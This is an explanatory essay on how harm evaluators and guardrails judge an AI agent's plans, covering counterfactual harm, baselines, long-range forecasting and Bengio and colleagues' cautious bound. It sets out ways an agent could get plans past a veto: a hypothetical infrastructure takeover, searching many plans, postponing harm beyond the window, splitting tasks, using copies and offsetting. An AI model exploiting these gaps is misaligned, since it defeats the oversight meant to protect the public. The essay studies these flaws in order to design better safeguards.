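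The rule forbids only new violations. If it forbids making a user's files readable by others and one file is already readable, the agent can leave that file as it is. One benefit of this limit is that such rules can always be obeyed together, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all. Duties to prevent harm can conflict, since saving one town from a flood may mean diverting the water into another.

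Weld and Etzioni could avoid the question of baselines because they assumed that only the agent changes the world. Under that assumption, doing nothing leaves everything unchanged, and no harm can arrive after the plan ends. Neither is true of a region with its own floods and epidemics.

Weld and Etzioni also considered a "vigilant" agent, which would prevent people from harming themselves. The designer could extend a rule to cover a named person's actions, or everyone's. They saw several problems. The agent wouldn't know what other people were trying to do, so it might tidy away their unfinished work. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. In a complicated world, it might also turn down useful requests and spend all its time checking for dangers. This last problem is like a small-scale version of plan C, because an agent that must watch for every danger has a reason to seek access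 to everything.

### Harm caused and harm averted

A more recent approach counts the harm an action causes separately from the harm it averts. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, which is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. The first harms no one, but half of the 20% killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 10%.

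For a harm that either happens or doesn't, their measure is

harm(a) = P(no disaster under the default action, but a disaster under a).

The formula for benefit is the formula for harm with the two outcomes swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the overall improvement, which is all that a comparison of total risks can measure.

Suppose plan C's takeover prevents four out of five of the disasters that would otherwise have happened, and the remaining 0.2% yearly risk comes from the fifth. The takeover then has a 3.0% chance (0.05 × 0.605) of causing a disaster in a region that would otherwise have gone fifty years without one. It has a 28.5% chance of averting a disaster, for a net reduction of 25.5 points, as before. If the evaluator counts only the harm, A scores 0 and C scores 3.0, so ordinary work now ranks ahead of the takeover instead of level with it. A veto at 5 points would still let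 C through.

The verdict depends on how much of the remaining risk the agent created, which the risk totals don't show. If the remaining 0.2% a year came entirely from new dangers created by the agent's management, C's total risk would still be 14.0%, but its counterfactual harm would be 8.5% and the veto would reject it. An evaluator that estimates only P(harm | action) can't distinguish these cases. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this point for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that the objective favors a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change.

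They illustrate the problem with an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. If the assistant maximizes the expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20. If it also penalizes variance, it never makes the clever trade, and with a strong enough penalty it cancels the investment, because its objective treats ordinary market losses as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalizes only the harm it causes never lowers Alice's expected return. An evaluator that counts every disaster in the region also treats losses the AI didn't cause as if it had caused them, and choosing plan C corresponds to canceling the investment.

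Counting harm separately doesn't mean ignoring benefits. Richens and colleagues combine the two as

score = benefit − (1 + λ) × harm,

where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to provide an equal benefit. For plan C to rank below ordinary work at fifty years, λ has to exceed 8.4. That is a strong aversion to causing harm, but not an absurd one. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues tried values of 10 and 100, and they consider a large value appropriate for medicine. At λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They also found that a somewhat lower dose than the most effective one could remove 90% of the harm at the cost of 2% of the treatment's effect.

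These calculations need a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. For the region, an evaluator would have to judge which disasters of the next fifty years would have happened anyway, which is harder than estimating how many there will be. The result also depends on the horizon. C's counterfactual harm is just under 5% in a one-year window but 3.0% in a fifty-year window, because the region is more likely to have a disaster without the takeover over fifty years than over one. A designer could correct for this by counting a disaster that arrives forty years early as a harm.

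The default action doesn't have to be inaction. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when testing a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging negligence. Choosing a default that includes expected duties helps the evaluator account for harm by omission. If an agent runs a dam and the default is to carry out scheduled repairs, skipping a repair counts as causing the flood that follows, but failing to take over the neighboring dam doesn't count as causing a flood there.

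*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default level of well-being, so designers can also settle the question by choosing the default. If the default for the region is its present 1% yearly risk, an agent that leaves the risk unchanged does no harm. If the default is a region without disasters, declining to take over could count as harmful.

The paper also replaces the usual test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the action. That test fails when several actions are each enough to cause the harm, or are together more than enough. Suppose an agent makes fifty purchases, and any forty would give it control of the electricity market. Canceling one would still leave it in control, so no single purchase passes the test, although together they plainly cause the takeover. Richens and colleagues object that the paper's definition counts some harmless actions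 as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. An evaluator could avoid part of the difficulty by comparing the whole series of purchases with making none.

### Baselines, rollouts and offsetting

Researchers face the same choices when they design impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward according to how much it changes the world. These penalties are meant to discourage side effects that nobody thought to list. Researchers commonly measure the change against one of three baselines: the state of the world at the start, the state it would have reached if the agent had never acted, or the state it would reach if the agent stopped acting now.

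If the baseline is the starting state, every natural change counts as damage. If the region started out free of disasters, the agent has a reason to keep it that way by any means available. This baseline therefore favors plan C for much the same reason that the plain harm score does.

The inaction baselines avoid this, but a comparison made right after an action misses delayed effects. With Plan B's shortcut, for example, the region looks normal until year 5. Inaction rollouts account for delayed effects by simulating two futures, one in which the agent takes the proposed action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The penalty depends on the differences between the two simulations at every later step. The flaw shows up if the simulations run for at least five years, so the length of the rollout serves as the evaluation horizon.

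Assuming that the agent does nothing after the action is often unrealistic. A surgeon who makes the first cut and then stops will probably kill the patient, so the simulation greatly overstates the danger of surgery. It understates the danger of a takeover in fifty small steps, because the first step alone doesn't lead to a takeover. The simulation could instead follow what the agent would really do next. The guardrail formula of Bengio and colleagues does this, since it changes the decision about one answer and leaves the system's behavior on all other questions unchanged. Surgery then looks reasonable again. But if the agent would reach the same position by another route whenever the guardrail blocks a step, the simulated futures with and without the step end up much the same, and the step appears to add almost no harm.

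The choice between the two inaction baselines matters most after the agent has changed something. Suppose plan C has succeeded, and that taking no further action would leave the agent in control. The risk over the next fifty years is then 9.5%. The agent could also take plan B's shortcut, which would raise the risk to 27.6%, or hand control back, which would raise it to 39.5%. A relative veto at 5 points gives these results:

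| Baseline | Take the shortcut | Hand control back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had never acted (39.5%) | passes | passes |
| The agent takes no further action (9.5%) | fails | fails |

Against the older baseline, the safety gained by the takeover makes up for the risk added by the shortcut, although the shortcut would fail if the agent proposed it alone. This is offsetting, in which one effect of an agent's actions cancels another in the total. Offsetting can also happen within a single proposal. If the agent bundles B with C from the beginning, the fifty-year risk is 31.2%, which is below the risk of inaction, so the bundle passes. But its counterfactual harm is 14.5%, so a veto that counts harm separately from benefit would reject it.

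Offsetting can also undo good outcomes if the penalty applies to every change, good or bad. An agent rewarded for saving a patient would incur the penalty, because the patient would have died if the agent had done nothing. It could keep the reward and cancel the penalty by letting the patient die the following week.

Updating the baseline at every step means the agent gains nothing from either trick, but it also makes existing conditions harder to reverse. In the table, the updated baseline forbids the agent from giving up control. It also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself, because once the agent has spilled oil on a road, the oil is part of the baseline. Weld and Etzioni wanted agents to clean up, so they added a weaker rule, "restore", whose baseline is the state of the world when the agent receives its command. Under this rule, an agent that decompresses files to search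 them has to compress them again afterward, unless that conflicts with the command. Using an updated baseline for new projects and an older one for repairs and for returning control to people might work better than any single baseline, but designers would have to decide which actions count as repairs.

### Searching for a plan that passes

So far the agent has offered three plans. A capable agent could generate thousands, discard the ones the evaluator rejects and carry out the most useful one left. The veto then helps determine which plan the agent chooses, even though the evaluator never ranks the plans.

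A small error rate becomes serious when the agent considers many plans. Suppose one plan in ten is dangerous, the dangerous plans serve the agent's goal best, and the evaluator misses 1% of them. If the agent considers ten plans, a dangerous one gets through about 1% of the time. If it considers a thousand, about a hundred are dangerous, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent. If the evaluator makes the same mistake about a whole family of dangerous plans, the agent needs to find only one of them.

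The gambling machine experiment contains a version of this problem. High payouts cause the explosions, so the agent's search for reward leads it toward the dangerous arms. Bengio and colleagues checked how often their cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. When set to consider few alternative theories, it still overestimated risk fairly often, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk. An evaluator can therefore look cautious on average and still underestimate the risk of the options an agent is most likely to pursue.

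A search can also find plans whose harm nobody records. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories, one in which H means that harm has occurred and one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. The data can't distinguish the theories until the recording first fails. Their cautious method helps because it considers both theories and acts on the more worrying forecast. If the correct theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

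A search can more easily get a harmful plan past the veto if the harm comes after the evaluation window ends. Suppose a relative veto has a ten-year window and the agent can vary plan B. Any version whose flaw causes a disaster within ten years adds about 18 points and fails, but a version that causes it in year 11 adds nothing and passes. The agent doesn't need to know that the window exists, because it only has to keep the versions that pass.

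Discounting makes the cut-off gradual but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 2 points, the flaw passes if the disaster comes in year 8 or later. A fifty-year cut-off is much later, which helps because people have more time to discover a flaw that takes 51 years to cause harm. But at fifty years the relative veto also allows the takeover.

Designers can't simply forbid agents to revise rejected plans, because a veto is often useful only if the agent can revise. Weld and Etzioni's agent satisfies its rule by backing up a file before deleting it, and Chen and colleagues' guardrail gives reasons for each rejection so that the agent can try again. But a revised plan can pass either because it removes the harm or because it postpones the harm beyond the window.

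Watching the agent may not reveal which has happened. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one of their examples, two models fit everything an observer has seen of a medical AI, including the effects of each treatment, but lead to opposite treatment choices for patients who also take a second drug. They prove that an observer can't work out from behavior alone how much harm an agent's model predicts its decisions will cause. So if an agent replaces a plan that fails in year 5 with one that fails in year 12, a developer watching it can't tell whether its model predicted the later failure.

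A more practical check would limit the number of attempts and judge any plan that passes only after many rejections over a longer window than usual. If the agent has only moved the harm from year 5 to year 12, a twenty-year forecast should find it, provided forecasts at that range are accurate enough to distinguish postponed harm from prevented harm.

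## How well harm can be forecast at long range

The evidence on long evaluation horizons comes from human forecasts that are now old enough to check, and from AI forecasters tested over weeks or months. Nobody has scored a harm evaluator's forecasts over twenty years, because the AI systems that could serve as evaluators are too new.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, which nobody could fully check until 2022. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that certain borders would change or that regions would secede. The researchers chose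 slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

The table gives the average Brier score, which is the squared error from the bank example. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The base-rate columns show the score from using the actual frequency of such changes as the forecast for every case. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

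| Forecast length | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists still did much better than the base rate when forecasting nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with time. How far ahead a forecast stays useful therefore depends heavily on its subject.

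Tetlock and colleagues caution against reading too much into these results, because the samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the questions were fairly easy and came from a calm period of history. There is little else to compare the results with. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, notes that older long-range forecasts are often too vague to score or depend on figures that nobody reliably collects anymore.

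A harm evaluator would also need finer distinctions than this study could measure. The study had forecasters answer in steps of ten percentage points and round to zero any probability that seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. In the running example, plan C (the takeover of a region's infrastructure) cuts the yearly risk of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Both figures would round to zero on this scale.

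Forecasts of rare catastrophes are especially hard to score. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average error would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. With only one outcome to score, nobody can tell whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky.

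### AI forecasters over weeks and months

AI forecasters have improved quickly on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. By July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets.

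The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where easy access to data helps AI systems. It also argues that if enough systems try, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reports that its AI system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, also calls the benchmark relatively easy.

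Tournament results support the same conclusion. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. In September, three AI systems came first, second and fifth in the platform's seasonal cup. The Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and that the cup covers only four months. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, told the newspaper that he thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

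It isn't clear that skill at forecasting four months ahead carries over to ten years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why the evidence covers only short ranges. To test a model on past events, researchers need questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ends. Newer models have more recent training data, which leaves a shorter period to test them on.

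Within the periods researchers can test, accuracy usually falls as the forecast horizon lengthens, but not always. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested models on events from May to August 2025 and found their forecasts got gradually worse each month. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two specially trained models scored lower on long horizons than on short ones, but a general model, GLM-5.3, scored 57.4 on long horizons and 48.9 on short ones.

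*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared 28 models over seven forecast lengths in simulated worlds, where researchers don't have to wait for the outcome. At the shortest length, the models with higher general capability forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest, they forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42, although the uncertainty ranges from −0.72 to almost zero. The more capable models' forecasts allowed for a crash as well as the others' did, but they also had higher high-end estimates that followed the current trend, which made them much less accurate when the trend broke. A disaster is often a break in a trend, so an evaluator chosen for its general capability, or for its record over a few months, could be a poor choice for forecasting harm at long range.

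### The difference an action makes

A relative veto depends on the difference between the risk under the plan and the risk under the baseline, so even a perfect forecast that the region has a 40% chance of disaster wouldn't be enough. Someone can forecast events well without knowing much about this difference. Over fifty years, the region's risk is 39.5% under plan A (ordinary work) and 51.6% under plan B (the shortcut with a hidden flaw). A forecaster who knew nothing about the flaw and answered 45% for both would have an expected Brier score of 0.248. A perfect forecaster would do only slightly better, at 0.244, because most of the score reflects chance that nobody can predict. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would take about a thousand such forecasts, each checked after fifty years. A good long-range record on events would therefore be weak evidence that a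 forecaster can judge plans.

In one respect, though, the difference is easier to forecast than the total. If an evaluator gets the background risk wrong, the error affects both probabilities and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the evaluator puts the region's yearly risk at 1% when it is really 2%. The ten-year risk under ordinary work is then 18.3% rather than the forecast 9.6%, but plan B adds 16.3 points rather than 18.1, which is a much smaller error.

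To forecast the difference, the evaluator also has to separate cause from correlation, as in the ambulance example. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting software, describes one function for forecasting what happens if the world turns out a certain way and another for choices the user controls. The guide gives no evidence of how accurate either function is.

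Astral Codex Ten's essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, describes an earlier test in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The essay adds that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. This underestimation matters for an evaluator that has to predict what an AI agent will be able to do with its resources in ten years.

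Researchers can replay a game with one decision changed, which they can't do with real history. *CivWorldBench* (2026) starts from a saved point in a simulated world and continues it in four ways: with no change, with a simple rerun, with a real change such as a bigger treasury or more frequent disasters, and with a placebo change that should have almost no effect. The researchers compare the real change with the rerun to avoid crediting the change with effects of reloading the game. Some chance variation remains, because an edit can alter which random numbers the game uses later.

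Early results from this kind of test are discouraging. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a small pilot in which the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell sharply when it had to account for a change to the simulated world. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the question had the same "if" form but described no real change, so the wording didn't cause the drop. The researchers present this as a trial of the method, and Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model.

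More reasoning may not improve long-range forecasts. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could pick the better option at decision points in long tasks. The models made most of their mistakes where the consequences took longest to appear. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of the related GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the hardest choices, which suggests that they recognized the difficulty but lacked information that would emerge only later in the task. This fits the earlier finding that a guard that forecasts within a task does better as the dangerous step approaches.

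### The cautious bound

If long forecasts are unreliable, an evaluator can allow for its own uncertainty. A 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, revised in 2025, gives a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. The evaluator keeps the theories that are probable enough given the data and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

To decide what counts as enough, the evaluator ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction ε of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Suppose there are four theories:

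| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% |

With ε = 0.05, the evaluator keeps the first three theories and drops the fourth, whose share is 0.01, so the cautious estimate is 20%. The weighted average over all four is 3.9%. An evaluator with a 5% veto threshold would therefore allow the action if it used the average, but reject it if it used the cautious estimate. With ε = 0.005, the evaluator also keeps the fourth theory, and the cautious estimate rises to 90%.

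Bengio and colleagues prove that

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability among the theories kept

holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at every point in time, if ε is smaller than δ times the weight that the true theory had before any data arrived. If that starting weight was one in a thousand and the designer wants 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε must be below 0.00005.

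The proof uses the fact that the true theory produced the data, so its weight is unlikely to collapse. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting to sell until it did, so the chance is at most 5%. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting value. As long as it stays above that level, the evaluator keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate can't be lower than the true one.

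The guarantee holds even if observations depend on each other and the world changes. The true theory must be on the evaluator's list with some weight from the start, and the list must be countable, meaning the theories could be numbered one by one. The evaluator must also compute the weights exactly, which no practical system could do for theories of the whole world. A second version of the bound needs only one cautious theory, the one with the highest product of weight and harm probability, but it assumes independent observations and holds only after some unknown amount of data.

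### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on the gambling machine described earlier, which researchers call a bandit. Each of its ten arms has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features count toward the payout, and an arm's average payout is the number of those features it has on. Each pull adds random noise to that average. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent begins by treating them as equally likely. A game lasts at most 25 pulls.

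The agent tends to choose arms with high expected reward. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each guardrail, at several thresholds for the chance of an explosion.

| Guardrail | Estimate used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | the actual chance of an explosion | almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | all theories, weighted by the evidence | no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true risk |
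| Cautious set, ε near 0 | the highest estimate among many theories | few explosions and little reward, even at higher thresholds |
| Cautious set, ε near 1 | the highest estimate among very few theories | many explosions, with more reward up to a point |
| Single cautious theory | the theory with the highest product of weight and harm | about as restrictive as the cautious set with ε near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge of the risk didn't help much at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% chance on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion. With ε near 1, the extra reward also began to disappear at that threshold, because so many games ended early. With intermediate values of ε, the cautious set performed about as well as the simple average and sometimes did worse on both explosions and reward.

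The settings that come with a guarantee are probably among the most restrictive. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence again requires ε to be below about 0.00005. When ε was near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every arm. In practice, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the guarantee requires, so a designer could choose a larger ε and still often be safe. But when ε was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms.

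This test is also easier than forecasting over decades, because every pull gives immediate evidence about which theory is right. If theories agree about the next ten years but disagree about the forty after that, no data the evaluator collects in the first ten years will change their relative weights.

### Why a longer window means more rejections

The paper doesn't compare evaluation horizons, but its bound implies that with a fixed threshold on total risk, a longer window can only add rejections. Any harm that happens within ten years also happens within fifty, so lengthening the window can't lower any theory's probability of harm. The evaluator also keeps the same theories, because their weights depend on past data, so the highest probability among them can't fall either.

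A single unlikely theory can have a large effect. Suppose one theory predicts that ordinary work will start a hidden process that causes no harm for ten years and then has a 2% chance of causing disaster each year. This theory predicts no harm in a ten-year window but a 55% chance of disaster in a fifty-year window. If its weight is one in a thousand, it adds less than 0.06 percentage points to the fifty-year weighted average, but it raises the cautious estimate to at least 55% if the evaluator keeps the theory. Longer windows allow more theories of this kind.

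Bengio lists excessive caution first among the open problems with the bound. The paper explains that some simple theories may fit even a very large dataset while treating harmless actions as harmful, and suggests that a mentor could show the agent which behavior is harmless. That works for harm that appears quickly, but a short demonstration can't show that an action will still be harmless in fifty years. Records of similar decisions from decades ago would help more, if there are any.

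Comparing each action with a baseline removes some of the unnecessary rejections, but the evaluator should subtract the baseline risk within each theory before taking the largest rise. Suppose one theory predicts a 10% risk under inaction and 30% under the plan, while another predicts 95% either way. Subtracting first gives rises of 20 and 0 points, so the evaluator uses 20. If it instead took the highest estimate for each option and then subtracted, it would get 95 − 95 = 0 and pass a plan that may add 20 points of risk. The guarantee still applies when the evaluator subtracts first, because if the true theory is among those kept, the true rise can't exceed the largest one.

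The second method ignores theories on which disaster is likely whatever the agent does. It still rejects an action if any remaining theory predicts that the action will lead to disaster in year 40. An equally plausible theory may predict that the action will prevent a disaster in year 40, but the method ignores that prediction because it uses only the largest rise in risk.

### Cluelessness and paralysis

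Philosophers have debated the same problem for human decisions. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (Lenman, 2000) argues that we have almost no idea whether the total consequences of our actions are good or bad. A drive to the shops delays other drivers by a few seconds. Some of them then conceive a child at a slightly different time, so a different child is born, with different descendants. Over the centuries these people will do enormous good and harm, and the effects the driver could foresee are a tiny part of the total.

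In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves replied that many of these cases are less troubling than they look. We have no reason to think that driving to the shops is more likely to lead to a future murderer than staying at home. The unknown effects are as likely to favor one choice as the other, so they cancel out in expectation. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save lives but may also change the size of the population, which could have further good or bad effects.

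In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen raise a problem for the view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. They point out that an ordinary car trip will probably cause some deaths in the distant future and prevent others. If the deaths a person causes count for more than those they prevent, the trip seems wrong, as does almost everything else the person could do. The person should then do as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen consider absurd.

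An evaluator that counts harm separately from benefit could run into this problem. Under Richens and colleagues' measure, ordinary work in the running example had no counterfactual harm, because the same disasters were assumed to happen with or without it. Suppose instead that ordinary work changes enough small events to make later disasters independent of those that would have happened under inaction, much as an edit in *CivWorldBench* changes the later random numbers. The total risk over fifty years is still 39.5%, but the chance that the region would have escaped disaster under inaction and suffers one under plan A is 0.605 × 0.395, or 23.9%. A veto at 5 points would reject ordinary work, even though the work adds nothing to the total risk.

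The takeover scores better than ordinary work on this measure. Its counterfactual harm is 0.605 × 0.140, or 8.5%, because fewer disasters would follow it. Only inaction scores zero, so the evaluator would either forbid every action or, if the agent had to act, prefer the takeover to ordinary work.

Greaves's reply to simple cluelessness is the most useful one for an evaluator that compares probabilities with a baseline. If unknown effects are equally likely in both directions, the chance of disaster is no higher under the action than under inaction. A relative veto would then allow ordinary work at any horizon. A similar reply to the paralysis argument is that people should judge an act by the risks it creates, and a drive to the shops gives nobody in particular a greater chance of dying. This also supports comparing probabilities instead of counting harms that occur in some futures and not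 in others. But neither reply helps if the evaluator then uses the most alarming theory it has kept, because the unknown effects no longer cancel out.

A harm evaluator shouldn't excuse an agent just because the harm comes about through other people's free choices. That rule would excuse an agent that starts a bank run or persuades someone to commit a crime, since other people carry out the harmful acts.

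MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to respond by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. An agent can escape paralysis by doing enough expected good for later generations to outweigh the harm it causes along the way. Whether or not this response is right for people, a harm evaluator that adopted it would return to the reasoning behind plan C.

Complex cluelessness is harder to answer, and plan C is an example. There are good reasons to expect that control of the infrastructure would prevent disasters, and good reasons to expect that the agent might misuse that control. These effects don't cancel when the plan is compared with inaction. In the earlier calculation, the verdict on the takeover depended on whether the yearly chance of disastrous misuse was 1% or 0.5%. No human or AI forecaster has shown that it can distinguish those two figures over decades.

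## Where an evaluation episode begins and ends

A designer who distrusts forecasts over decades may give the evaluator a short horizon, and then has to decide when that period starts and ends. A one-year window can move forward with every action, so that the evaluator always looks a full year ahead. Or the year can be an episode with a fixed end, after which the count of harm resets to zero.

A fixed end is easy to exploit. If the episode runs from January to December, the evaluator judges an action on 1 January by a year of consequences and an action on 30 December by only two days of them. A plan that takes a week to cause harm will pass if the agent proposes it late enough. A moving window avoids this, but the evaluator then judges each action separately and ignores the risks the agent has already taken. To limit total risk, someone has to decide when to start and stop adding it up. Training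 needs a boundary too, because developers can't teach an agent to ignore what happens after an episode unless the episode ends.

### Steps, tasks, conversations, dates and walls

Software can end an episode after each step without any judgment, since it already records every action. *CORA*, the safeguard for mobile devices, counts harm per step, and MONA's training also uses one-step episodes. But each step changes things that later steps use. For example, an agent may save a false account number and later use it in a payment that looks routine.

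A task seems a more natural unit, but it is hard to say when one is over. An agent that can declare its own task finished can do so just before the harm would count, or split one project into ten tasks so that the count of harm restarts with each one. Tasks also leave files behind, and a script that an agent schedules for next month will run even if no one is still counting its effects.

The effects of one chatbot conversation can carry over into the next. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and the user remembers earlier ones even when the model starts with no record of them. Someone who has come to depend on the chatbot is still dependent when the next conversation starts.

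Episodes bounded by calendar dates are harder for an agent to abuse than episodes bounded by tasks, because the agent can't move a date. But the dates are unrelated to what causes harm, so the flaw in plan B, the shortcut that may fail in year 5, is as dangerous the day after a yearly count restarts as the day before.

Physical isolation keeps effects from getting out of a sealed computer, rather than just leaving them uncounted. It is also the least practical boundary, because the results of useful work eventually have to leave the room, and they have effects outside once someone takes them out.

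Most of these boundaries can be bypassed by running several copies of an agent. If a company runs a hundred copies and holds each to a 1% risk, their combined risk can reach 63%. One copy can also leave a file that another reads, so a plan continues while the risk count starts again from zero. A designer could respond by keeping one total for whatever carries the effects, such as all the copies that share files or all of a user's conversations. This makes episodes longer, and some would never end.

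### How accepted risks add up

In Bengio and colleagues' exploding-bandit experiment, a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gave a 93% chance of an explosion, because the chance of getting through all of them was 0.9^25. The table shows the cumulative risk for other per-step limits and numbers of steps.

| Risk accepted at each step | 25 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
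| 1% | 22.2% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk at 10%, the designer would have to limit the risk per step to 0.42% over 25 steps, and to about 0.001% over 10,000. At 10,000 steps, an evaluator would have to tell a risk of one in 100,000 from two in 100,000, a far finer distinction than any forecasting record can confirm.

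These figures assume that each step's risk is independent. If all 25 steps depend on the same faulty component, the total may be no higher than 10%. Adding the separate risks gives a cautious estimate, because the total can't exceed their sum, however the risks are related, provided the evaluator estimates each one correctly given what has already happened.

### A limit on each answer and a limit on the whole deployment

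Besides the threshold α for single answers, the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues has a limit for the whole deployment, A_safe. The residual risk of a predictor is

max(0, logit P(H | the guardrailed predictor runs throughout) − logit P(H | the system never answers)),

where H is the specified harm and P is the Bayesian posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if this figure exceeds A_safe.

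The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. But even if a predictor matches the posterior exactly, enforcing α on every answer doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect, and they treat the limit on the total as a further condition that someone has to check or assume for each kind of harm and each deployment.

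With α at 0.1, an answer that passes can multiply the odds of harm by up to 1.105. If a hundred such answers contribute to the same harm and their effects on the log-odds add, they can multiply the odds by up to about 22,000, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%.

The effects of separate answers may also overlap. Suppose two answers contain the same dangerous instruction, and each is predicted to go out whether or not the other does. Withholding just one would prevent no harm, so each appears to add none, although together they cause all of it. A designer therefore needs to establish how the effects combine before working out the total from the figures for single answers.

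The limit on the whole deployment has its own weakness. It applies to net risk, so an action that lowers risk can offset one that raises it. A deployment that carried out both the takeover and the flawed shortcut would have a residual risk of zero over fifty years, because the two together are less risky than inaction. A guardrail that limits single answers, with α at 1, would block the shortcut, because it would raise the log-odds of disaster by 1.3 once the takeover was complete.

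Lowering A_safe tightens the standard for safety without changing how the guardrail behaves. More predictors then usually count as dangerous, so the theorem's bound may get weaker. Bengio and colleagues leave this trade-off to the designer.
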